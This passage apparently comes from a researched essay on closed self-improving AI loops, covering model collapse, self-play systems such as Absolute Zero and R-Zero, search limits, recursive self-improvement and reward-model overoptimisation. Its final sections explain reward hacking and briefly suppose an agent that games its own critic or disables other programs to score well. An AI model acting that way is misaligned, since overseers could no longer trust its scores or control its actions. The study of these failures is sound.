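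They also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on encyclopedia articles. They had it write a continuation for every passage in the training set, trained the next model on these continuations, and repeated the process. Later models still learned something about the articles but predicted them less well. They increasingly wrote text that the first model considered very likely, along with some that it would never have written. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

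The generation method probably contributed to the narrowing. The model searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, and such a search favours common phrases from the start.

### Keeping the old data

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation of data replaced the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and either replaced the old stories or added the new ones to them. The models got steadily worse at predicting real stories when the old ones were replaced, but their error stayed level or fell when the old ones were kept.

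Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control in which the collection grew just as fast but contained only the newest model's stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

To see the difference, suppose each generation fits a straight line to its data, then uses the line plus random noise to produce the next batch. If generation i trains on all i batches, including the original, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data. Its noise moves the line 1/i as far as it would if the generation trained on that batch alone, and contributes 1/i² as much to the expected squared error.

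| Training data for each generation | Error after n generations | Error after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | n | 100 |
| Newest model's output only, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| All batches, including the original | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.6 |

The unit is the error of the first generation. The first two sums grow without limit, but the third never exceeds 1.65.

A closed system can use this remedy because its designers can keep the initial data in it and let the system add to them. But when Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly despite accumulation. The models kept producing both men and women but stopped producing details such as glasses.

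Researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse or only postpones it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work on both sides, including a result that a loop needs a non-negligible share of real data. If each generation adds a batch the size of the original data, the original data make up only 1% of the total after 100 generations. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for repeated Gaussian estimation.

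Part of the dispute is about what happens after infinitely many generations, which may not matter much in practice. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that when new data replace old, the variance of the Gaussian survives only if the sample size grows faster than linearly over the generations. With 100 samples in the first generation, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and so on, the growth is only linear, so the variance eventually collapses. But by the formula above, 93% of it would remain on average after 1,000 generations, compared with 0.004% if the sample size stayed at 100.

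Schaul also needs the loop to do much more than avoid collapse. A loop with bounded error still represents its original data fairly well, but his agent is supposed to become much better than those data.

### What a filter can and cannot do

These models learned from everything their predecessors wrote, whereas Schaul's agent would receive scores and could learn mainly from its better work. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this kind of filtering in a simple statistical model and finds that filtering can turn deterioration into improvement in the short term, depending on how much data is generated and how strict and biased the filter is.

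Filtering can also narrow the data, even with an exact checker. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of algebra and geometry problems and solves 90% of the algebra problems but only 10% of the geometry problems. If it trains on all its verified solutions, nine tenths of its training data will be algebra, so it will train least on the field where it is weakest. The system can correct this by taking equal numbers of solutions from each field, but only if it already distinguishes the fields. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that biased selection can speed up collapse.

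### Absolute Zero

A filter also cannot supply tasks that nobody has set. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model invents its own programming tasks and then learns to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the input 3 gives the output 7. The model may have to do one of the following:

- predict the output from the program and the input (deduction);
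- find an input that makes the program produce a given output (abduction);
- write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs (induction).

The same model acts as proposer and solver. The proposer sees some of its earlier tasks and a request for something different. Python runs each proposed program to make sure that it works and gives the same result twice, and later checks the solver's answer. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer receives

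r = 1 − s, if 0 < s < 1
r = 0, if s = 0 or s = 1

Zhao and colleagues say they aim for moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest rewards to tasks that are almost too hard. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 7/8 and a task solved four times earns 1/2.

This method comes close to a closed system, since it needs only a pretrained model and a Python interpreter. It raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. The coding model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only coding tasks. Larger models improved more, with a gain of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights and 13.2 at 14 billion.

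Self-play raised the general-purpose version of the 7-billion-parameter model from 39.8 to 46.8, about the same as the 46.7 scored by the developer's own instruction-trained version. Self-play did about as well as the usual methods without needing their data, but these results don't show an agent going far beyond what those methods achieve.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what they contributed:

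| Training of the general-purpose model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Proposer does not see earlier tasks | 43.8 |
| No training for the proposer | 45.4 |
| Full system | 46.8 |

Using three kinds of task and showing the proposer its earlier work each had a larger effect than training the proposer. The differences were small and come from tests on a single model, but they fit the view that variety matters. The results also mean that much of the variety came from the researchers, who chose the kinds of task and wrote the prompt asking the proposer for something different.

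### Trivial tasks and early peaks

According to Liu and colleagues, the proposer in Absolute Zero tends to drift towards trivial problems such as f(x) = x, a program that returns its input. Zhao and colleagues used this function as their only seed example, but they also show much more varied tasks that the model invented later.

The reward should discourage such problems, since a task the solver always gets right earns nothing. But an invalid proposal earns −1, so a trivial task that is sure to run can be a safer choice than an ambitious one that might fail. Every valid task also enters the store of examples for later proposals, even if it earned no reward. These rules may help explain the drift, though neither paper tests this.

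R-Zero (2025) extends the idea to questions that no program can check. As in Language Self-Play, a challenger writes questions for a solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which the solver is unsure, which encourages questions at the edge of the solver's ability. But the solver can also be unsure because a question is ambiguous, and practising on ambiguous questions teaches it little.

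Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero's overall performance improved quickly, peaked early and then declined. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the proposer's questions stop developing early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. It attributes this to ordinary-language questions lacking the kind of rules that limit and check what players do in games. The paper's remedy is to randomly withhold words from the proposer so that it cannot keep repeating the same patterns.

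Different wording does not guarantee different content, however. "How long does a car take to travel 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour?" and "When will a 60-litre tank be empty if it loses 30 litres an hour?" share few words but require the same division. R-Zero measures repetition by the overlap of words, so it can mistake such questions for variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) instead compares the skills that questions require, and gives the challenger

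R = R_uncertainty − αP_repetition − βP_memory

α and β set the strength of the penalties on questions that resemble others in the same round or in earlier rounds. The penalties remove one easy way for questions to appear varied, but they also make the system depend on its own measure of which skills are the same, which could be wrong.

Another approach divides an archive into many categories, which someone still has to choose. A success in one category then cannot replace the contents of another. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes this as a standard way to avoid settling on a single kind of solution.

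Controlling difficulty can reduce variety. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) lets the solver try each proposed problem eight times and discards those it always or never solves. This makes sense because its training algorithm learns from differences between good and bad attempts. But if the solver has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all eight about two thirds of the time, so the filter discards many problems the solver could have learned from.

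The system can't measure difficulty reliably where no program can check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that proposers in such fields favour neat, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as subtle metaphors and unusual logical paradoxes. Random sampling also tends to lose rare cases like these.

### More tasks without more to learn

Liu and colleagues argue that these loops stall because they produce more data without giving the model more to learn. They say the proposer, the solver and the verifier, which scores the answers, must all improve together. If only the solver improves, the proposer's tasks become too easy and the verifier may no longer be able to judge the solver's answers.

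To test this, they trained a model with 3 billion weights for nine rounds using the Absolute Zero method. After each round, they estimated the tasks' epiplexity, which is the amount of structure a learner with limited computation can extract from them.

| Task | Proposer's reward, first to last round | Solver's reward, first to last round | Range of epiplexity, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
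| Induction | −0.78 to −0.33 | −0.30 to −0.15 | 76–474 |
| Abduction | −0.15 to −0.46 | 0.15 to 0.94 | 49–183 |
| Deduction | −0.07 to 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.32 | 45–160 |

The abduction results show the problem most clearly. The solver's reward rose almost to the maximum of 1 because it was getting nearly everything right, while the proposer's reward fell because it was finding fewer valid tasks that still challenged the solver. The solver's reward alone would have suggested steady progress.

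Liu and colleagues take the large fluctuations in epiplexity as evidence that the loop fails to produce a growing supply of learnable structure. The figures don't show a steady increase, but they are weak evidence that the tasks themselves fluctuated so much. The values fall into two widely separated groups. For induction, five of the nine lie between 76,000 and 77,000 bits and the other four between 459,000 and 474,000. The estimate depends on which pass through the training data gives the best balance between model length and error. If that choice shifted from one pass to another, the estimate would jump even if the tasks had hardly changed.

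Liu and colleagues also say that the solver became less capable, but they give no test scores to support this.

They propose three remedies. The first is to pass the solver's improvements on to the proposer and verifier, for example by having the stronger solver help write better tasks. The second is to enlarge the model, or give it more reasoning time, as the tasks become more complex. Both could work inside a closed system if its designers provided enough hardware. The third is to have the system look for outside information suited to its current weaknesses, such as documents on a subject where the solver keeps failing. They consider all three necessary, but their experiments do not test whether they work.

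The third remedy opens the loop to outside information. Liu and colleagues justify it by saying that a closed loop can use only the information it already has. This limit prevents the loop from learning new contingent facts but not from deriving new knowledge, so it need not stall in mathematics or programming. In practice, outside documents can still help by suggesting tasks that the model would have been unlikely to invent.

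Designers could instead include a fixed library in the closed system, but Liu and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the system would train repeatedly on the same material.

Access to outside information doesn't guarantee continued progress either. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies R-Zero's method to an agent that can search for information, partly because earlier systems lacked varied data. Liu and colleagues report that its performance also peaked early and then declined. Chen and colleagues describe a study that found self-play keeps working only with control over which data enter training and a reward tied to something real. If either fails, self-play normally collapses.

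### Many language games

Schaul's remedy is to have the agent play many language games, which are exchanges whose rules can be written in code and that end with a score for each player. Debates, negotiations and the tasks in Absolute Zero can all take this form. Schaul takes the term "language game" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from how people use them with one another.

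Schaul's definition of a language game includes any interactive way of producing data with a usable score, so he calls it almost a tautology that language games meet the need for data and feedback. His substantive proposal is that the agent should play *many* narrow games, because designing a reliable score for one narrow game is much easier than designing one for everything the observer wants. He also doubts that his circle of philosophers would play any single game for thousands of years.

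There is some evidence that conversation alone would not keep self-generated data broad. Chen and colleagues report that when language models talk to themselves over many turns, the conversations drift towards similar states whatever the starting topic.

*PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) is a small test of learning from several games. It uses seven of its 15 games for training. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it. A program runs each game and calculates the score. Overall performance is the share of games that players complete within the rules, multiplied by how well they do in those games.

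The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights in two main ways. In imitation training, it learned from successful games that various other models had played. In reinforcement learning, it played each game eight times, with copies of itself in any other roles, and learned from the scores.

| Training | New rounds of the training games | Games not used in training | General knowledge and reasoning |
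|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |

Imitation made the model much better at the games it had trained on but worse at almost everything else in the table. Reinforcement learning improved it less on the training games and more on games it had not practised. This supports Schaul's hope that narrow games can teach broader skills.

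Most of the improvement on unfamiliar games, however, came from completing more of them within the rules. The share completed rose from 55% to 67%, while the quality of play in completed games rose only from 45 to 50. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 47.4 on the unfamiliar games without this training. The general knowledge and reasoning score hardly changed, so training on seven games did not make the model broadly more capable. The experiment was also too short to show whether the variety would last.

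### Choosing the games

People wrote all the Playpen games. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the models invented individual tasks, but people set the rules for inventing them. Schaul suggests that an agent could eventually choose its own games and invent new ones, first by varying existing games, then by combining them, and finally by starting from scratch. He acknowledges that this creates a "second-order" coverage problem, since the agent must keep its games varied as well as its texts. For example, an agent could invent thousands of word puzzles but no game that requires it to weigh historical evidence.

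Schaul would therefore add a meta-critic, which judges whether a game is worth playing. This is easier than judging every answer, because the system can let the agent play a game for a while and look at the results before deciding, and one badly designed game does little harm among many useful ones.

But the meta-critic also needs a standard, and the observer cannot provide one after the system has closed. Schaul suggests sealing in a set of test tasks that resemble what the observer cares about. If the set is small, a useless game can seem helpful by chance. Suppose the system trains a separate copy of the agent on each of 1,000 useless games, and every copy has a 50% chance of answering each test question correctly. With 100 questions, the best copy will score about 66%, so its game will seem to have helped by 16 points. With 10,000 questions, the apparent gain shrinks to less than two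 points. A larger set reduces the effect of luck, but it still contains only tasks that the designers thought to include.

The other option is to measure learning progress and favour games at which the agent is improving. Cowsik and colleagues used a similar reward in their zero-data experiment, and their generator produced increasingly useful data. Schaul leaves open whether such a measure would preserve variety in the long run. An agent could make steady progress on larger and larger sudokus for years without learning anything else the observer wants.

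Using a variety of games therefore makes coverage depend on which games are chosen. This can make broad coverage easier to achieve, because designers can inspect a list of games more easily than billions of generated texts and can deliberately include neglected subjects. Once the system is closed, though, the variety of the agent's data depends on the games the designers included and the rule they gave it for choosing and inventing more.

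## What "limited only by time" amounts to

Even with reliable scores and well-chosen games, a closed agent would still need time to learn. Schaul writes that Socratic learning is "only limited by time" apart from misalignment, which could mean any of three things:

- Performance has no ceiling, so the agent eventually passes any level the observer names.
- Performance has a ceiling, and the agent eventually gets there or very close.
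- Performance improves fast enough to matter to the people who built the system.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A score that rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, halving the distance to 100% each time, keeps improving forever but never passes 100%. An agent that proves one new theorem every million years may have no ceiling, but it would be too slow to be useful.

Schaul's argument best supports the claim that the agent eventually reaches a ceiling. His evidence that reinforcement learning works at scale comes from agents that mastered particular games and problems, given enough experience. He can't conclude that progress will be fast, because he sets aside the resources it would require. He can conclude that there is no ceiling only if the agent's capacity keeps growing, since he accepts that a fixed structure limits how good an agent can become.

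Where an exact checker exists, the claim that an agent will eventually succeed is almost trivial. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that a program could find any proof that exists by trying all possible proofs in turn, without ever studying mathematics. With unlimited time, an agent in these fields would not need to learn at all, because learning only helps it find solutions faster.

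### The cost of a long proof

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with 10 options at each step. A blind search takes about 10^50 tries, or about 3 × 10^33 years at a billion tries per second. Faster computers barely help, because doubling the speed adds only about 0.3 steps to the longest proof within reach.

Now suppose the agent knows five lemmas, each ten steps from the one before, and the fifth is the theorem itself. It can search for each ten-step proof separately, which takes 5 × 10^10 tries in total, or 50 seconds. This takes far fewer tries than a single fifty-step search because the options multiply with each step of a search, while the tries for separate searches only add up.

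Most of the value of a learning loop therefore lies in finding the right lemmas. Collecting them is not enough, because each stored lemma adds an option at every step. An agent with 10,000 lemmas and no idea which are relevant would need about 10^40 tries to find a ten-step proof. In Schaul's example of the search for one proof, the collection keeps growing, so the agent must also learn when to use each lemma.

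Learned judgement can greatly shorten the search. If training narrows the ten options at each step to two worth trying, the 50-step search takes about 10^15 tries, or 13 days. Adding the five lemmas reduces it to 5,120 tries.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about search in general. Beyond toy problems, giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every field, including chess. Progress has come from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and estimates of which options are promising.

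### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that a search with no learning can be, in one sense, almost as fast as the best possible method. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two programs. Someone who doesn't know which will solve a problem faster can run both at half speed and wait at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone.

Levin search does this with every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they can't all get equal shares of the time. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 2^(−l). The search works in rounds:

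1. Set a budget of t steps.
2. Run each program of up to log₂ t bits for t × 2^(−l) steps and check its output.
3. If no output is correct, double t and start again.

Programs that would run forever do no harm, because each one stops when its time is up.

If the best program for the problem is l bits long and takes T steps, then Levin search takes at most about

2^(l+1) × T

steps, according to the analysis in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). The factor 2^(l+1) depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. So on large enough problems, Levin search will beat any method whose running time grows faster than that of the best program.

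The factor makes the search useless in practice. A program of 100 characters takes about 800 bits, which gives a factor of about 10^241. Marcus Hutter later found a version that reduces the factor to just above 1. But it first has to search for proofs about how programs behave, and *The New AI* warns that the fixed delay this adds may also be huge.

Learning can reduce Levin's factor. Achille and Soatto credit Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, with observing that experience lets a solver describe useful programs more briefly. If an agent gives a 40-bit routine a 10-bit name, a program that uses the routine once becomes 30 bits shorter, and Levin search finds that program about a billion times faster.

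Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this. For a solution h and training data D, the greatest possible speed-up satisfies

log speed-up = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the algorithmic information that the data and the solution share. Each shared bit can halve the search time. In the example above, knowing the five lemmas made the search 2 × 10^39 times faster, which corresponds to about 131 bits.

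This theorem also limits what a closed loop can do. The result on Kolmogorov complexity implies that a system's later contents hold little algorithmic information beyond its initial contents and rules. Practice therefore hardly raises the maximum speed-up, but it can bring the agent much closer to it. The theorem applies to the search after training and does not cover the time training takes.

### What a power law implies

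Under a power law like the one fitted to the zero-data self-play results, halving the reducible loss (the part that computation can remove) takes 2^(1/α) times as much computation. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. The last column of the table assumes that this growth continues.

| Exponent α | Computation needed to halve the reducible loss | Years at fourfold growth |
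|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 times | 2.5 |
| 0.123 (zero-data self-play, tested on web text) | 280 times | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 5 |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10 |

A sealed system with fixed hardware would progress far more slowly. With an exponent of 0.1, a system that had run for one year would have to run until year 1,024 to halve its reducible loss, and for about a million years to halve it again. Schaul's suggestion that limits on computing power may be temporary therefore depends on someone outside adding hardware. New chips need not carry any information about the world, so adding them might not break his definition of a closed system, but the agent would not be responsible for that part of its progress.

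A small fall in error can still matter a lot on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake only 0.5% of the time. If it halves its error rate to 5% per step, it succeeds 7.7% of the time, about 15 times as often. A slow fall in loss can therefore produce a fast rise in the success rate the observer sees, at least for a while.

### Does reinforcement learning level off?

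Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how performance changes with computation during reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on a fixed set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. For a fixed model and fixed data, they fitted the curve

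R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times C_mid.

When the researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, it closely predicted the second half. The ceiling also depended on the training setup. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model had a higher ceiling too. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. A closed system would benefit from improvements that raise the ceiling only if it made them itself.

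*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond what most projects can afford. Before then, a simpler rule also fits well:

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

where b and C_ref are constants. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points. The rule must fail eventually because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but for a long time the data may not show where. A steady rise during training is therefore weak evidence that there is no ceiling.

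These experiments used a fixed set of problems. An agent that kept inventing suitable harder ones might avoid this particular ceiling, but there is little sign of this in the self-judged training described earlier, where most of the gains came within a few rounds.

### Limits that more time does not remove

A fixed model has a finite number of possible settings. One with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(128 billion). At least one setting must therefore be the best by the observer's measure, so performance can't keep rising forever. A store of lemmas outside the model avoids this limit only until the system runs out of memory. Schaul notes that letting an agent change more of its own structure can only raise its potential ceiling, since it could always restore the old structure, but that the learning process might still keep it from reaching that ceiling. An agent that modifies itself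 is also still limited by its sealed hardware.

Some problems have no general method of solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An agent can run a program and see it stop, but if the program is still running after a thousand years, the agent has no general way to know whether it ever will. The agent could keep settling individual cases forever without finding a method that works for all of them.

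Other questions, such as whether an untested drug works, need an experiment. A closed system can't run one, and an open system has to wait for the result. Genewein and colleagues count this delay among the limits on an AI far more capable than people, unless it can simulate the relevant living body or economy accurately enough.

### When improvement speeds up improvement

The estimates so far assume that the learning method stays the same. If better agents also find better ways to learn, progress could accelerate. Two papers from September 2026 model this possibility in open research systems that rely on people, hardware and outside data. They can show how this feedback might behave, but they do not measure how fast a closed agent would improve.

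Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much each improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. The model has a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

The gain, a, is how much a small rise in capability would increase the productivity of later research if all of the benefit got through. A fraction, χ, of that benefit gets through testing, training and the other stages of building the next system. The hardness, σ, is the rate at which further improvement becomes more difficult.

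Suppose a research group has a small lead ξ over where it would otherwise have been. If v is its current speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement helps with further research, the lead changes at the rate

dξ/dt = −vσξ(t) + vχaξ(t − τ)

The first term shrinks the lead because the next problems are harder. The second increases it because earlier improvements help with current research. Ignoring the delay, the lead grows if χa is larger than σ, that is, if R is above 1. More money or staff would raise v, but because v multiplies both terms, this can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying.

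For example, if a small improvement makes research 6% more productive and further progress 4% harder, R is 1.5. Even with unlimited research speed, the lead can grow by at most a factor of R in each delay period. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, that is at most 50% every six months.

Burtsev also considers a frontier, the most that a given research approach can achieve. As capability approaches it, hardness grows without limit and R falls towards zero. The table shows his simulations with a six-month delay. The baseline has no feedback, and the others differ only in the gain.

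| Gain a | R at the start | Years to 50% of the frontier | Years to 80% of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose these values for illustration and says that the results are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the gain or the hardness directly. Still, the simulations show that feedback can matter a great deal without becoming self-amplifying. With a gain of 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet the system gets to 80% of the frontier 22 years sooner than without feedback. The simulations also show that progress can accelerate and still have a ceiling, since even the fastest run has the same frontier as the others. A new research approach could move the frontier, but the model does not predict when anyone will find one.

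### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the strength of the feedback in today's AI industry. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers, the amount of hardware and the other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, it would if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

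They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points on this index.

The remaining quantity is how much one extra point increases research effort. The researchers have almost no direct evidence about this, so they work out how large the increase would have to be. If one point adds 15%, 0.065 points add about 1%, so the original 1% improvement leads to another of the same size, and progress accelerates only if one point adds more than about 15%.

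Their rough estimate is 9%. In a survey by Anthropic, the company's engineers said its models made them about four times as productive. Those models had gained 16 points on the index over the previous year or so, and growth of 9% per point compounds to roughly a fourfold increase. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, so the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration.

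The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure even lower. But 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful for research, so the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A loop that is too weak to raise its percentage growth rate can still keep improving. In the simplest version of their model, if the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of the level already reached, the level grows with the square of time. Its percentage growth rate keeps falling, but the level has no ceiling.

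Bottlenecks can also limit progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that cost to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues describe such cases as temporary "growth spurts". They also think acceleration is more likely in fields where results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Those fields are also where a closed agent could have an exact checker.

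However, their 9% figure does not apply to such an agent. It comes from engineers who chose the problems, corrected the models' mistakes and tested new systems on outside tasks. The condition for acceleration holds the number of researchers constant, whereas a closed system would have no researchers and would have to do all of that work itself, with the hardware and data it started with.

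## How internal feedback departs from the intended goal

Schaul accepts two limits on Socratic learning, time and what he calls gradual misalignment. People use "misalignment" for two different problems, and an agent can have either without the other.

In Schaul's sense, misalignment means that internal feedback no longer tracks the observer's measure. A mathematics agent that learned to answer "0" to every question and got full marks from its own critic would be misaligned in this sense, but harmless. In discussions of AI safety, the word more often means that an agent does things people don't want, such as deceiving them. An agent that proves theorems by disabling other programs on the same computers would be unsafe, but it could score well both internally and with an observer who only checks whether it proves theorems. The evidence in this section concerns feedback, so it bears on safety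 only as far as the observer's measure includes safe behaviour.

Internal feedback can depart from the observer's measure in two ways. If the reward is fixed, as with a reward model trained on human preferences and then frozen, the agent may find answers that score well without being good. If the agent judges its own work, its judgments can also change, because each round of training alters the model that does the scoring.

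### Why more learning does not repair the score

Schaul's point that reinforcement learning can correct behaviour but not feedback applies to any system that steers by a measurement. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the basic rule of feedback control as

u = K(r − y)

where r is the target, y is the measured result, K is the strength of the response, and u is the correction. A thermostat set to 20 degrees heats the room until its thermometer reads 20. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the room settles at 18. A better heater gets the room to 18 faster, and nothing in the loop reveals the mistake. Someone would need a second thermometer.

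In reinforcement learning, if a critic gives a persuasive fallacy 0.9 and a valid but clumsy argument 0.8, training makes the fallacy more common because it optimizes for the critic's scores. A closed system could include a second critic to correct the first, but training would then depend on the second critic's judgments, and its own mistakes would go uncorrected.

### Picking high scorers

Even an unbiased critic gives too rosy a picture once an agent starts selecting answers by score. Let V be an answer's true quality and X the critic's error, so that the score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent, both follow a bell curve, and both average zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the expected quality of an answer with score u:

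E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, because high-scoring answers tend to have both above-average quality and errors that raise their scores.

The best-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.8, both measured in standard deviations of true quality. For the best-scoring of 10,000, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7. The gap between score and quality widens with more answers, but quality keeps rising. With this kind of error, half of the apparent gain is not real, but further selection never becomes harmful.

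The result depends on how often the critic makes extreme errors. Suppose instead that its error exceeds x on one answer in 100x², while true quality still follows a bell curve. The table compares how often quality and error would each exceed a given level.

| Level | Quality exceeds it | Error exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 900 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,500 |

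An answer that scores just above 2 is usually good, but a score above 5 nearly always results from a rare, large error by the critic in scoring an ordinary answer. An agent that accepts only higher and higher scores will therefore end up with answers of average quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, as selection becomes stricter, the average quality of accepted answers can approach that of unselected ones. This happens for a broad class of errors that are independent of quality and have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of accepted answers instead grows without limit.

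They also show that a common safeguard, penalising a model for moving far from its starting point during training, can fail if the errors in the reward have heavy tails. The model can then produce a vastly overrated answer once in a great many attempts and behave normally the rest of the time. Its average reward can become arbitrarily high, although it has hardly moved and its answers are no better than before. Putting an upper limit on the reward rules this out.

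The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. One reward model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. These results are reassuring about rare, enormous errors, but the favourable theorems also require errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably false in practice.

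### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured what happens with real reward models. Paying people to judge as many answers as the experiment needed would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights provided the standard of true quality instead. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, and then optimised a language model against a small one. The large model corresponds to Schaul's observer, because after supplying the initial comparisons it was used only to measure the results.

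To describe how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and π(y) is its new probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new model always gives an answer that the old one gave an eighth of the time, it is log 8, or about 2.1. The researchers worked with its square root, d.

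They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and the gain in true quality followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how much the model gains at first, and β reflects how quickly exploitation of the reward model reduces that gain.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 0.9 at d = 1, 2.1 at d = 3, and a peak of 2.5 at d = 5. The gain falls to 2.1 at d = 7 and zero at d = 10, beyond which the selected answers are worse than the model's original ones. These values of α and β are only for easy arithmetic, since reaching d = 5 would require picking the best of about 200 billion answers. In the largest real test, with 60,000 answers, d was about 3.2. The researchers had chosen their formula using at most 1,000 answers,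 and it predicted the larger test well.

The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The small reward model's score keeps rising long after true quality starts to fall, so an agent that sees only this score has no reason to stop optimizing.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to text unfamiliar to the reward model. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer ones higher far past the point where length helps. Selection among independent, bell-shaped errors cannot explain the fall, because quality never declines in that case. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, while a penalty on KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping optimization earlier. The experiment leaves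 out the difference between the preferences people record and what they actually want, which is another source of error.

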